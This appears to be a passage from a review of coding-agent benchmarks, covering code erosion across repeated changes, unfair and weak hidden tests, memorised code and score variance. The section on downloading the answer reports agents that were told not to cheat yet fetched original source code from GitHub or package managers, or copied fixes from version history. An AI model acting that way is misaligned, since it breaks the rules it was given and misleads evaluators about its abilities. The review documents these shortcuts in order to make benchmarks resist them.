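The 45.5% is not the share of solutions that a maintainer would merge. The share that cleared every blocker must be at least 45.5%, because a solution that clears them all can still lose points on minor criteria. Code quality alone also can't explain the lower scores in version 2.0, because the new reference solutions change 89% more lines on average and Cognition added 43% more blockers, covering correctness as well as design.

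### Decay over repeated changes

A poor structure may do no harm until someone has to change the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this by having agents extend their own programs. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages, and at each stage the agent sees its earlier code but not its earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, and finally three more languages. An agent that designed its tool only for Python would have to redo much of its work.

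Two scores track quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how far a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, or CC, which is roughly one plus the number of branches in a function. Each function has a mass:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose `expenses` has three functions. One has a CC of 2 and 4 lines, for a mass of 4. Another has a CC of 3 and 9 lines, for a mass of 9. The third handles all the commands and has a CC of 12 and 25 lines, for a mass of 60. Erosion is 60/73, or 0.82. If a programmer removed two branches from the third function, its CC would be 10 and erosion would drop to 0, although the program had barely changed. Because the score can change sharply in small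 programs, averages over many programs are more reliable.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. From the first stage to the last, the average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity (CC) of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's `main()` function grew from 38 lines to 240, with the same code repeated for each of seven command options. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of stages, and no agent passed every stage of any problem.

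Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 human-written Python repositories. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these repositories and 0.68 in the agents' code, and verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human repositories. They also report that erosion grew five times faster per step in the agents' code, but a step was a whole new feature for agents and a single commit, which may be a small fix, for humans. Some of the difference in verbosity comes from the measure itself, because the researchers wrote its patterns partly to catch habits they had seen in agents.

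When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it fully passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The code started out cleaner but in most cases still got worse with each stage.

Erosion in this sense measures little about architecture because it does not account for which modules depend on which. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared the changes agents made to two architectures and found that SlopCodeBench's erosion score pointed in the opposite direction from the paper's own structural results.

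Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, studied dependencies in real projects. They compared 74 Java repositories that had started using coding agents with 77 similar ones that showed no sign of using them, from six months before adoption to six months after. Each month, a tool counted architectural smells, warning signs such as circular dependencies and oversized packages. The tool can count these without knowing the intended design, which open-source projects seldom record.

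Adoption had no clear effect on the number of smells (an increase of 1.1%, p = 0.82), but the amount of code grew by 12.8%. Smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7%, even though the projects had about as many structural problems as before. Larsen and Moghaddam warn that any score divided by code size can mislead in this way when agents make projects larger.

Their result is consistent with SlopCodeBench, because a function can become far more complicated without creating a new dependency between packages, as with a 240-line `main()`. They cite an earlier study of 806 repositories that adopted the coding tool Cursor, where code complexity rose by 41%.

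## Where the hidden tests come from and whether they are fair

Hidden tests can make models look worse than they are by rejecting correct code, usually because a test requires something the specification doesn't mention. They can also make models look better than they are by accepting wrong code, because the suite checks too little.

Suppose the original `expenses` has a private helper, `_clean_amount`, which is meant only for use inside the project and strips currency signs from the amounts in a spreadsheet. A hidden test that imports `_clean_amount` fails for any agent that did the same job in another function. If the test spreadsheets contain no refunds, which users enter as negative amounts, a tool that skips negative amounts would pass every test and still give wrong totals.

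Weak tests are easier to expose than tests that reject correct programs, because one wrong program that passes is enough to show that a test is weak. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that a failure alone doesn't show whether the program or the test is at fault. Someone has to judge that from a specification written in ordinary language.

### The original project's tests

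NL2Repo-Bench uses the original developers' tests, which saves a lot of work. The benchmark includes only repositories that passed their own test suites, so its builders know that working software can pass. But the developers wrote those tests to maintain one particular codebase, where every helper already has a name and a location.

SWE-bench Verified also takes its tests from the original developers, and a correct solution can fail them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task to fix a tool that ignores Python's type hints when drawing class diagrams. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct fix without a function of that name fails with an import error.

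NL2Repo-Bench uses very detailed specifications to try to keep its hidden tests fair. A scanner listed each repository's classes, functions and constants, and annotators described each one. Agents then attempted the tasks, and a senior engineer read the failed tests to find failures caused by the specification or the environment.

Even so, mismatches with the tests remained common in *NL2Repo-Bench*. The agents were probably at fault for mismatches in function signatures, since the specification gives the signatures. An annotator could more easily leave out a class attribute or the exact wording of an error message, so the specification may be at fault for mismatches in those details.

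### Tests written for the benchmark

E2E-SWE wrote new tests and used the original ones only to learn what the software should do. Each test uses the software through its public interface and checks only what a user could observe. E2E-SWE wrote the specification after the tests, then compared the two one check at a time. If a test depended on a choice the specification left open, either the choice was added to the specification or the test was loosened.

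Tests made this way are more likely to check too little than to be too strict. Ding and colleagues did not try to maximize coverage of the original code, and authors could leave out functions that were trivial or hard to test. The specification then describes only what the tests check. A full pass means the agent built what the specification describes, which may lack features of the original.

Zero2Repo rewrote the original tests to fit the Interface Contract and made sure that the expected answers never come from the agent's own code. For example, the test for a message-signing library calculates the correct signature independently. If the test instead used the library to both sign and verify a message, an agent could use the same wrong formula for both steps and pass.

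### The original program's outputs

*RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes its correct answers from the original software, as ProgramBench does. Agents must rebuild libraries in a different programming language, from Python to JavaScript in 400 tasks and from C or C++ to Rust in 200.

Each task starts with a short program that calls between 1 and 20 of a library's functions. The agent sees this program and four examples of its inputs and outputs. It writes the same program in the new language, along with the library code that the program needs, which is usually only part of the library. It may not use outside packages, call the original library or read its source. Ding and colleagues count 35 source repositories behind the 600 tasks, so many tasks share a library.

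A language model proposed 60 sets of inputs for each program's hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues ran the original program 20 times on each set and discarded sets that caused an error or gave different outputs on different runs, for example because the output included the time. About 40 sets per task remained. The agent's program passes the task only if its output matches the original's, character for character, on all of them.

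The table shows the share of tasks passed by five of the 12 models, in two harnesses.

| Model | Python to JavaScript, OpenHands | Python to JavaScript, mini-SWE-agent | C/C++ to Rust, OpenHands | C/C++ to Rust, mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5% | 54.7% | 44.6% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.8% | Not tested | 35.5% | Not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 33.8% | 33.0% | 43.5% |
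| GLM-5 | 27.5% | 45.5% | 23.5% | 38.5% |
| Ernie 5.0 | 19.5% | 20.8% | 14.0% | 20.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average in both directions and with both harnesses. With mini-SWE-agent, it passed 65% of the Python-to-JavaScript tasks rated easy and 45% of those rated hard. In the failures Zhang and colleagues analysed, crashes were rare, but about 40% of the code that ran gave a wrong output.

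An agent can also use the original program to check its work. In one experiment, a second agent made up new inputs, ran the original on them and sent any mismatches back for repair. With DeepSeek V3.1 in OpenHands, the share of Python-to-JavaScript tasks passed rose from 26% to 36% after one round and 43% after two. The second round barely changed the share of individual outputs that matched (61.4% to 61.6%), so it seems to have mostly fixed the last few errors in nearly correct programs. A developer building something new has no original to compare against, so these gains may not carry over to ordinary work.

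Exact comparison makes it clear what counts as a pass, but a trivial difference in formatting can fail a task. Python prints the decimal number one as `1.0` and JavaScript prints it as `1`, so a mathematics library could get every result right and still fail. The instructions tell the agent to match the formatting exactly, so the test isn't unfair, but the score partly measures how well the agent imitates the original. If a bug in the original gives the same output every time, that output also counts as correct.

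Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a partly machine-made benchmark has no built-in guarantee of quality, but they argue that the results are valid because newer models in a family score higher than older ones. This is weak evidence of fairness, because newer models could still score higher if a fifth of the tasks were impossible for every model.

### What line coverage leaves open

Programmers wrote RealBench's tests, with some help from GPT-4o and from the projects' existing tests, and a second programmer checked them. The tests run an average of 79.76% of the lines in the reference repositories, from 91% at Level 1 down to 73% at Level 4. Li and colleagues write that coverage above 70% at every level ensures the benchmark can evaluate correctness effectively.

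Coverage counts every line the tests run, even if no test checks the result, so more than a fifth of wrong code could get through. A suite that ran every line of `expenses` and checked only that nothing crashed would have 100% coverage and accept any totals. RealBench's tests do check results, but the coverage figure would be the same if they didn't.

Checking the result may not be enough either. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from Django, a web framework, in which the code has to pass a database password to another program as text. The correct fix converts the password to text first. The original test ran the faulty line and checked its result, but only with the password `secret`, which is already text. No test used a number as the password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

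Li and colleagues also report coverage for the reference code, which differs from the code a model writes. A model might add a special case for amounts over 1,000 that the reference lacks, and no test would reach it. Low coverage of the reference code still reveals gaps in the tests. At Level 4, about 27% of the reference lines never run during the tests, so a model could get the behaviour in those lines wrong without losing a point.

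### How often tests reject correct code

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks had already been screened once. *RoboBugBench* (2026) reports that 93 annotators examined 1,699 tasks and flagged 61.1% for unfair tests.

In its 2026 review, OpenAI examined 138 of the remaining 500 tasks, choosing ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, as with `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, they checked functions that the description did not specify. One such task came from a change that fixed three faults in a mathematics library, and its tests cover all three although its description covers only one.

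The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI selected because a model kept failing them, and an unfair test is one reason a model would keep failing. If none of the other 362 tasks had a problem, the overall share would be about 16%.

Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the description and tests for each of the 500 tasks and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models flagged the tests as too strict in 23% of tasks. On a separate set of tasks with known answers, the two models together caught 89% of the unfair tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

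In one flagged task, a date-selection form crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the form to return the text `0-0-0`, which the description doesn't mention. A fix that returned the values the user typed would stop the crash but still fail the test.

Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests and ran them on 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed, enough to add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 leading submissions. Some of these patches may still be incorrect, since 29% of the failed patches also passed when the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. But the gap between 61% and 29% is large and supports the view that many of the original rejections were wrong.

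OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated pipeline with human supervision flagged 27.4% of them as broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 34.1% broken. These figures cover misleading descriptions and overly weak tests as well as overly strict ones. Aggarwal and Hu's judges found overly strict tests in 35%.

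DeepSWE is another coding benchmark. According to Ding and colleagues, its builders audited 789 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro and judged that the tests had rejected a reasonable solution in 24.0% of those attempts.

Models can pass some broken tasks. If the 27.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks that are broken were all impossible, no model could score above 72.6%, but OpenAI reports a pass rate of 80.3%. A model may happen to include the detail that a test requires or reproduce the original fix from its training data, or the tests may be too weak to catch its mistakes.

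### How often tests accept wrong code

Yu and colleagues tried to measure this second error on SWE-bench Verified. They collected 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests, and strengthened the tests in two stages. First they added tests for lines near the fix that the existing tests never ran. Then they had a language model write plausible but wrong fixes, kept the ones that still passed the tests, and added tests to catch them.

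The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

New tests can also be too strict. According to the review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues found new tests tied to the reference fix in 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed them before the main evaluation. If they missed any, some of the 2,184 patches were correct.

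Other estimates vary considerably. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study of three systems in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, and a manual analysis of 251 patches in which 12.75% were wrong but passed. *RoboBugBench* cites an estimate that 29.6% of passing patches behave differently from the reference fix, but some of those differences may be harmless. On this evidence, between about one in twelve and one in five passing patches are wrong for the agents and tasks studied.

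*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that running only the test files changed in the original fix, and skipping the other existing tests, notably inflated scores. It also found that 36.4% of the definitely wrong patches were wrong because they made additional, faulty changes to behaviour.

On SWE-bench Verified, overly strict tests and overly weak tests distort scores by similar amounts. Loosening strict tests would raise the leading submissions' scores by about 7 to 12 points, and Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 14.6. The errors don't simply cancel out, because they affect different tasks and help some agents more than others.

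Each task in these benchmarks is a change to one part of an existing project. A test suite for a whole repository has to check far more behaviour, which creates more opportunities for both errors.

### How E2E-SWE repairs its tests

Ding and colleagues therefore put every E2E-SWE task through several rounds of review by language models. One reviewer sees the tests and the original repository but not the specification, and checks that the tests cover the main functions properly. Another sees the specification and the tests but not the repository, and looks for anything the tests require that isn't in the specification. Withholding the repository here makes sense because the agent won't have it to fill in missing details either.

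Next, coding agents attempt the task, and a reviewer examines each failed test to decide whether the agent or the task caused the failure. Another agent then revises the specification or the tests. Real attempts can expose assumptions that nobody noticed while reading. For example, if an agent prints `7.5` instead of `7.50` and the specification doesn't mention decimal places, the reviewer would have to send the task back.

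Ding and colleagues later used the same kind of review to estimate how many faults remained. They took one full run from each of four models, 744 attempts in total, and had Claude Opus 5 judge every failure. In 29 attempts, it attributed at least one failed test to a fault in the task. If those tests were ignored, 16 of the 29 attempts would pass, and the other 13 would still fail because of the model's mistakes.

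Sixteen is 2.2% of all attempts and, based on the models' average scores, about 4% of the failed ones. The rate is low, but the judge was a language model and one of the four under review. Ding and colleagues warn that it may have attributed failures to the task when the requirement was elsewhere in a long specification, which would make the true number lower.

It could also be higher, because the audit repeats a procedure that the builders had already used to find and repair faults. The audit would probably miss any kind of fault that the procedure tends to miss. Having engineers judge a sample of failures would be a better check. The audit also covered only failures, so it can't show how often wrong code passed.

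### How Zero2Repo tests its tests

Zero2Repo checks directly for weak tests. After an agent produces a repository that passes, the builders break it on purpose and run the suite again. They damage a behaviour the specification requires, replace the whole project with an empty or hollow one, or add a forbidden shortcut. The suite must reject every altered version and accept a reference implementation adapted from the original project.

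For `expenses`, one broken version might leave the last entry out of each total. If all the tests still passed, the builders would need to add a test with a known total. Unlike line coverage, this check shows whether the tests fail when the code is wrong.

The check found that one suite accepted a program that read or wrote data even though the specification forbade it. In another task, no test would fail if a program broke the specification's rule about status codes. Yang and colleagues fixed such faults and repeated the review until a round found no more, which took one to four rounds for each of the first 11 tasks.

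Inserting bugs into working code shows only whether the test suite catches those bugs. The *Zero2Repo* paper does not report how many broken versions the builders tried, so readers can't tell how thorough the check was. The check also can't reveal tests that are too strict, because the reference implementation is based on the same choices as the original and therefore passes them.

The results give some indirect evidence on whether the hidden tests are too strict. Three runs passed all 507 tests for the YAML library, so agents can meet its requirements without seeing the tests. Three of the strongest runs each failed two tests, which might suggest that those two were unfair if no other run had passed them. No agent solved the navigation filter, so an unfair test remains a possible explanation there.

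### NL2Repo-Bench, hard or unfair?

The low scores on NL2Repo-Bench could mean that agents are bad at building libraries or that the tests are unfair. The paper reports an experiment that bears on this, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in Claude Code, received the hidden tests along with the specification.

| Tasks | Average test pass rate, specification only | Average with tests visible | Full passes, specification only | Full passes with tests visible |
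|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (26) | 51.8% | 73.2% | 1 | 9 |
| Medium (46) | 44.5% | 67.5% | 1 | 7 |
| Hard (32) | 25.1% | 35.6% | 1 | 2 |
| All (104) | 40.2% | 59.4% | 3 | 18 |

The 19-point gain has at least two possible causes. The tests may have supplied details missing from the specification, in which case they were unfair when hidden. They also let the agent find its own mistakes, which would have helped even with a perfect specification. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

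Even when the agent could read every requirement in the tests, including the names of any private helpers, it failed to fully pass 86 of the 104 tasks. Missing details therefore can't explain most of this 2025 agent's failures. On the hard tasks, seeing the tests added only one full pass.

The results of newer models need a different explanation. Ding and colleagues ran 13 models from 2026 on the same 104 tasks, once each and without network access. Eleven of the models each fully passed 8 to 15 tasks. The table compares the results of seven of the 13 models on these tasks with their results on E2E-SWE.

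| Model | NL2Repo-Bench, full passes of 104 | NL2Repo-Bench, full resolution | E2E-SWE, full resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 | 22.1% | 67.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 20 | 19.2% | 65.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 14.4% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 12.5% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 8.7% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9 | 8.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 7.7% | 61.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's solve rate on E2E-SWE was about five times Gemini 3.6 Flash's, but it solved one fewer task on NL2Repo-Bench. If the NL2Repo-Bench tasks were simply difficult, the stronger model should have done better on them too. The reference repositories in NL2Repo-Bench are also smaller than those in E2E-SWE, and models wrote less when attempting its tasks. Ding and colleagues suggest that vague requirements and overly strict tests make many of these tasks effectively unsolvable.

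Even a small share of unfair tests could make correct programs fail most tasks. If each task had 100 tests, and each test had an independent 2% chance of rejecting correct code, correct programs would pass every test on only about 14 of the 104 tasks.

Long test suites could also lower the scores even if the tests are fair, but they probably aren't the main reason. Zero2Repo's suites have between 80 and 585 tests, and its leading agent passed 15 of the 17 suites in full. That agent uses a newer model than any in the table, so the comparison is only suggestive. Long specifications may also lower the scores, because a model can overlook a stated requirement. Those in NL2Repo-Bench average about 18,800 tokens (words or parts of words), several times the typical length in E2E-SWE.

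The two highest scores, from Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, don't settle the question either. These models may be better at working out what the original developers would have done, or they may remember some of the original code, which would supply details missing from the specification.

Unfair tests seem the most likely main reason such different models score so close together on NL2Repo-Bench. But Ding and colleagues built a competing benchmark, and they offer this only as a possible explanation. They did not report auditing the failed NL2Repo-Bench tests as they did for E2E-SWE. They also reported only full passes, so a model that passed 8 tasks may have come very close on many others. A low full-resolution score on NL2Repo-Bench is poor evidence that a 2026 model can't build a working Python library.

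## Recalled code and shortcuts

In most repository benchmarks, a model has to rebuild software that is already public. If the original code was in the model's training data, the model may reproduce parts of it from memory. An agent with internet access may be able to download the project instead. Either way, a passing score is weaker evidence that the model could build something new.

Contamination means that a model's training data included material from the test. SWE-bench Verified is a known case. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI's audit found that leading models could reproduce details of a solution word for word when given only the task's identifier.

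Yang and colleagues deliberately chose Zero2Repo's first 11 tasks, which include tomli and the command-line framework Click, from projects that models have very likely encountered in training. They expect higher scores there than on unfamiliar projects. In their published results, agents solved these 11 tasks in 100 of 198 runs (51%) and the other six in 34 of 108 (31%). Memorization could explain this gap, but so could other differences between the tasks. Eight of the first 11 are Python projects, compared with one of the other six, and the six include the navigation filter that no agent solved.

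### Measuring copied code

Ding and colleagues looked for copying in E2E-SWE by comparing each generated repository with its reference. They split the code into tokens, such as names and punctuation marks, and listed every run of 12 consecutive tokens in each file. If G is the collection of runs in the generated code and R the collection in the reference, then

containment = |G ∩ R| / |G|

This is the share of 12-token runs in the generated code that also occur in the reference. Suppose the original `expenses` contains this method:

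```python
def total(self, category): return sum(e.amount for e in self.entries if e.category == category)
```

If each name or symbol is one token, the method has 27 tokens and therefore 16 overlapping runs of 12 tokens. If a model writes exactly the same line, containment is 100%. If it changes only the method's name, to `sum_category`, two runs no longer match and containment is 14/16, or 87.5%. If it changes only the variable `e` to `entry`, containment falls to 0%, because every run includes at least one `e`.

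Low containment is weak evidence that a model remembered nothing. *RecreationWorld* (2026), which compared recreated software with the originals line by line, warns that exact matching misses recalled code whose names or structure have changed. High containment across a whole repository is much harder to explain by chance.

The table shows the results for one run of each model on the 186 tasks. The last column compares each model's solve rate on its tasks above 50% containment with its solve rate on the rest.

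| Model | Highest containment on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% | Difference in solve rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 | +9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 | +5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 | Not reported |
| Eight other models | 11.1% to 33.3% | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |

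Some overlap is normal, because programmers often write common operations the same way and the specification fixes the public names. None of the eight models in the last row exceeded 33.3% on any task, which suggests how much overlap to expect for these reasons. A match of 98% almost certainly comes from memory, because the agents had no network access.

A model can also score well with little exact copying. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2% of tasks over its four runs, and its highest containment in the run checked for copying was 14.4%.

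### Did the copying raise the scores?

Ding and colleagues conclude that a large overlap with the reference by no means guarantees that a model solves the task, and the small differences in solve rates support this. Containment is the share of the generated code that overlaps with the reference, so a model that recalls one file perfectly but leaves out the rest of the project has a containment of 100% and still fails. Models also generally wrote much less code than the reference repositories contain.

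But the comparison can't show whether memory helped, because the tasks with high overlap may differ in difficulty from the rest. If popular projects are easier to remember but harder to build, Claude Fable 5 might have solved far fewer of its 30 high-overlap tasks without memory, and the difference of −0.6 would hide a real benefit. If the remembered projects are simpler than average, the +9.6 for Claude Opus 5 could have nothing to do with memory. It would help to know how often models with little overlap, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the same 25 tasks.

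The 9.6-point gap could also be due to chance, because with 25 tasks in one group and 161 in the other, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points.

Copying on this scale can't have added more than 13 points to Claude Opus 5's score, because its 25 tasks are 13% of the benchmark. If the 9.6-point difference were entirely due to memory, memory would have added only about 1.3 points. Neither figure includes recall on tasks below the 50% threshold.

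*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested models' recall of code more directly. In its benchmark, agents make a series of changes to existing Python projects. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave models the first 40% of passages from the original developers' changes and asked for the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2% of the passages almost word for word, compared with 15.1% for Claude Fable 5, 14.1% for Claude Opus 5, 4.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and at most 1.7% for the GPT, GLM and Kimi models.

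Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 27 passages exactly, but its solutions to the corresponding tasks contained on average only 20% of those passages' lines. A model can therefore have memorized code and still write something different, so containment may understate how much it has memorized.

The four Claude models showed no clear advantage on the projects they had memorised. Their success rates on these projects ranged from 7.2 points lower to 10.6 points higher than on other projects, and all four confidence intervals for the difference included zero. The intervals are wide, though, and Cuadron and Gupta caution that a non-significant difference does not show that the rates are equal.

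Recall can also show up in an agent's working notes. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), agents rebuilt biological AI tools from either the full research paper or only its abstract. A language model read the transcripts of 72 runs and found clear recall of details missing from the supplied materials in 7, and weaker signs in another 17. Most of these runs involved one tool. For that tool, exact matches of at least 25 tokens averaged no more than 6.3% of the code for any model, so matching alone would probably have missed much of this recall.

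### Date filters expire

A benchmark can avoid contamination by using only projects newer than a model's training cut-off, the date when its training data ends. RealBench uses projects from December 2024 to May 2025. Li and colleagues correctly say that this filter works because the projects are later than most models' cut-offs, but in their discussion of data leakage they say that the collection date is earlier than the models' release, which would make contamination more likely.

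The *RealBench* paper gives release dates for the six models but not their training cut-offs. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B came out before December 2024, so their training data can't have included the projects. DeepSeek-V3 came out that month, so its training data could have included very few of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4 came out in April and May 2025, so the date filter gives less assurance that they weren't trained on the projects.

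The later models had no obvious advantage. When models wrote each repository all at once, the three earlier ones averaged a test pass rate of 15.5% over the four levels, and the three later ones averaged 12.0%. When they wrote file by file, the averages were 17.0% and 15.7%. The models differ in many other ways, but these figures give no reason to think that memory drove the published ranking.

The filter offers no such protection for many current models. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cut-off of August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic lists June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, 13 months after the end of RealBench's window. Its training data may still exclude some or all of the projects, but the dates can no longer show that it does. If a 2026 model scores much higher on RealBench than the original six did, some of the gain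 could come from recalling code it saw in training.

*TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from data-science competitions, filters the models instead, testing only those whose training data ends before the competitions start. The earliest competition began in late October 2025. This check is sounder, but it excludes newer models whose training data extends past those dates. A new repository can also still contain old code that its developer copied from an earlier project.

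### Downloading the answer

Date filters don't stop agents from looking up the code during the test. In an early trial of ProgramBench with internet access, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the original project and downloaded its source code from GitHub. To find out how common this was, Yang and colleagues gave four models unrestricted internet access but told them cheating was not allowed. Nine language-model judges from three model families then checked each run for signs that the agent had looked up the source code or submitted a wrapper around the original program. A run counted as cheating if at least five judges found a violation.

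The judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. Looking up source code accounted for 79% to 95% of the flagged runs of the first three models. In ProgramBench's main evaluation, the agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up source code. These figures show how often agents used the shortcut when it was available, but not how much it would have raised their scores.

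The exact rates are uncertain, because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the first three models. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of outside libraries stored on the machine, which five of the nine judges called cheating. On another, it read a project's public documentation online, which four called cheating. People could reasonably disagree about both cases, so more judges would not necessarily have settled them. Yang and colleagues decided to block internet access entirely, which seems right when a ban still leaves a fifth or more of a model's runs under suspicion.

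Che, Ge and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour in *GameLogicBench*, a benchmark of video-game programming. When agents had network access, they copied code from the original public repositories, and the researchers warn that this can inflate scores on tasks set in real projects. All their reported scores come from runs with outside access blocked.

### Closing the other routes

Even with the network turned off, an agent can copy an answer that is already on the machine. In SWE-bench, some agents found the fix in a later version of the project that was still in its version history. The benchmark's maintainers closed this loophole in October 2025. ProgramBench deletes the original version history and compiles the program in a separate container, so no leftover source files reach the agent. Before testing, it also removes any copies of the original program from the submission.

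Zero2Repo blocks code-hosting sites and prevents the package manager from installing the original project. After submission, a scan rejects code that imports the original package. Blocking only the hosting sites would not be enough, because some ProgramBench agents got the source through a package manager.

Zero2Repo also gives its tasks neutral names, such as Tomlparse for tomli and Optlyn for Click. This makes the original projects harder to find by searching, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still recognise a project or recall its code. A specification for a TOML reader with a `parse_float` option is still a strong clue that the project is tomli.

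In another ProgramBench experiment, models had to use a different programming language from the original project, so they couldn't copy its source word for word. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the rest hardly changed. The Claude models may have relied on remembered code, or they may have been weaker in the languages they switched to. A model could also translate code from memory, so the restriction doesn't remove every benefit of having seen the original.

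New specifications and tests, like those in E2E-SWE, prevent a model from recalling the test answers, but project code it remembers can still pass. Private projects and software written for a benchmark offer stronger protection. GameLogicBench uses purpose-built games for 49 of its 72 tasks. This protection weakens once the solutions become public, since later models may train on them. Keeping the tasks private avoids that problem but makes it harder for outside researchers to check whether the tests are fair. Zero2Repo plans to replace its tasks over time, drawing new ones from recently published projects and, where possible, private ones.

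## Variation between runs, harnesses and budgets

GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of Zero2Repo's 17 tasks in one harness and 12 in another. A score applies only to a particular combination of model, harness, budget and set of tasks, and changing any of them can change the score. A second run often gives a different result even when all four stay the same.

### The standard error of a score

The standard error estimates how far a score typically falls from the one the agent would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. If an agent attempts N tasks once each and solves a share p of them, then

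standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

Solving 15 of 17 tasks gives a pass rate of 88%, with a standard error of about 8 points. At the same pass rate on 186 tasks, the size of E2E-SWE, the standard error is about 2.4 points. With 17 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 66% to 97% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. That range includes every result from 12 to 16 solved tasks.

Running the benchmark again reduces only part of this error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the benchmark contains these questions and not others. With K runs of each task, the formula becomes

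standard error = √((D + R/K) / N)

Here D is the variance in success rates between tasks, and R is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink R/K towards zero but leave D unchanged.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results from running agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. By the first formula, a single run has a standard error of 2.1 points. Averaging ten runs reduces it to about 1.6 points, but more runs cannot bring it below 1.5, because that much comes from the choice of tasks.

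Claude Opus 5 scored 67.7% on E2E-SWE, averaged over four runs. The standard error of that score must be between 1.7 and 3.4 points. It would be 1.7 if every task were equally hard, and 3.4 if each task had the same outcome in every run.

Two agents that attempt the same tasks can be compared more precisely than these errors suggest, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. In Wang's example, the models solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems. A difference between two models' scores has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the scores are treated as unrelated. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

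### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models in two harnesses and at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, and the best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A reported gain of two or three points could therefore easily be luck if each agent was run only once.

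Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word, did not remove the variation. Small rounding differences in the computation can still change a word, and that change can affect an agent's later steps. In two runs of one task at temperature zero, the model's output was identical for 93 tokens before the wording diverged. One run then searched a single file and inserted code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. RealBench also had models pick the most likely word, which Li and colleagues describe as deterministic, and used one attempt per repository, so its scores probably contain some unmeasured run-to-run noise.

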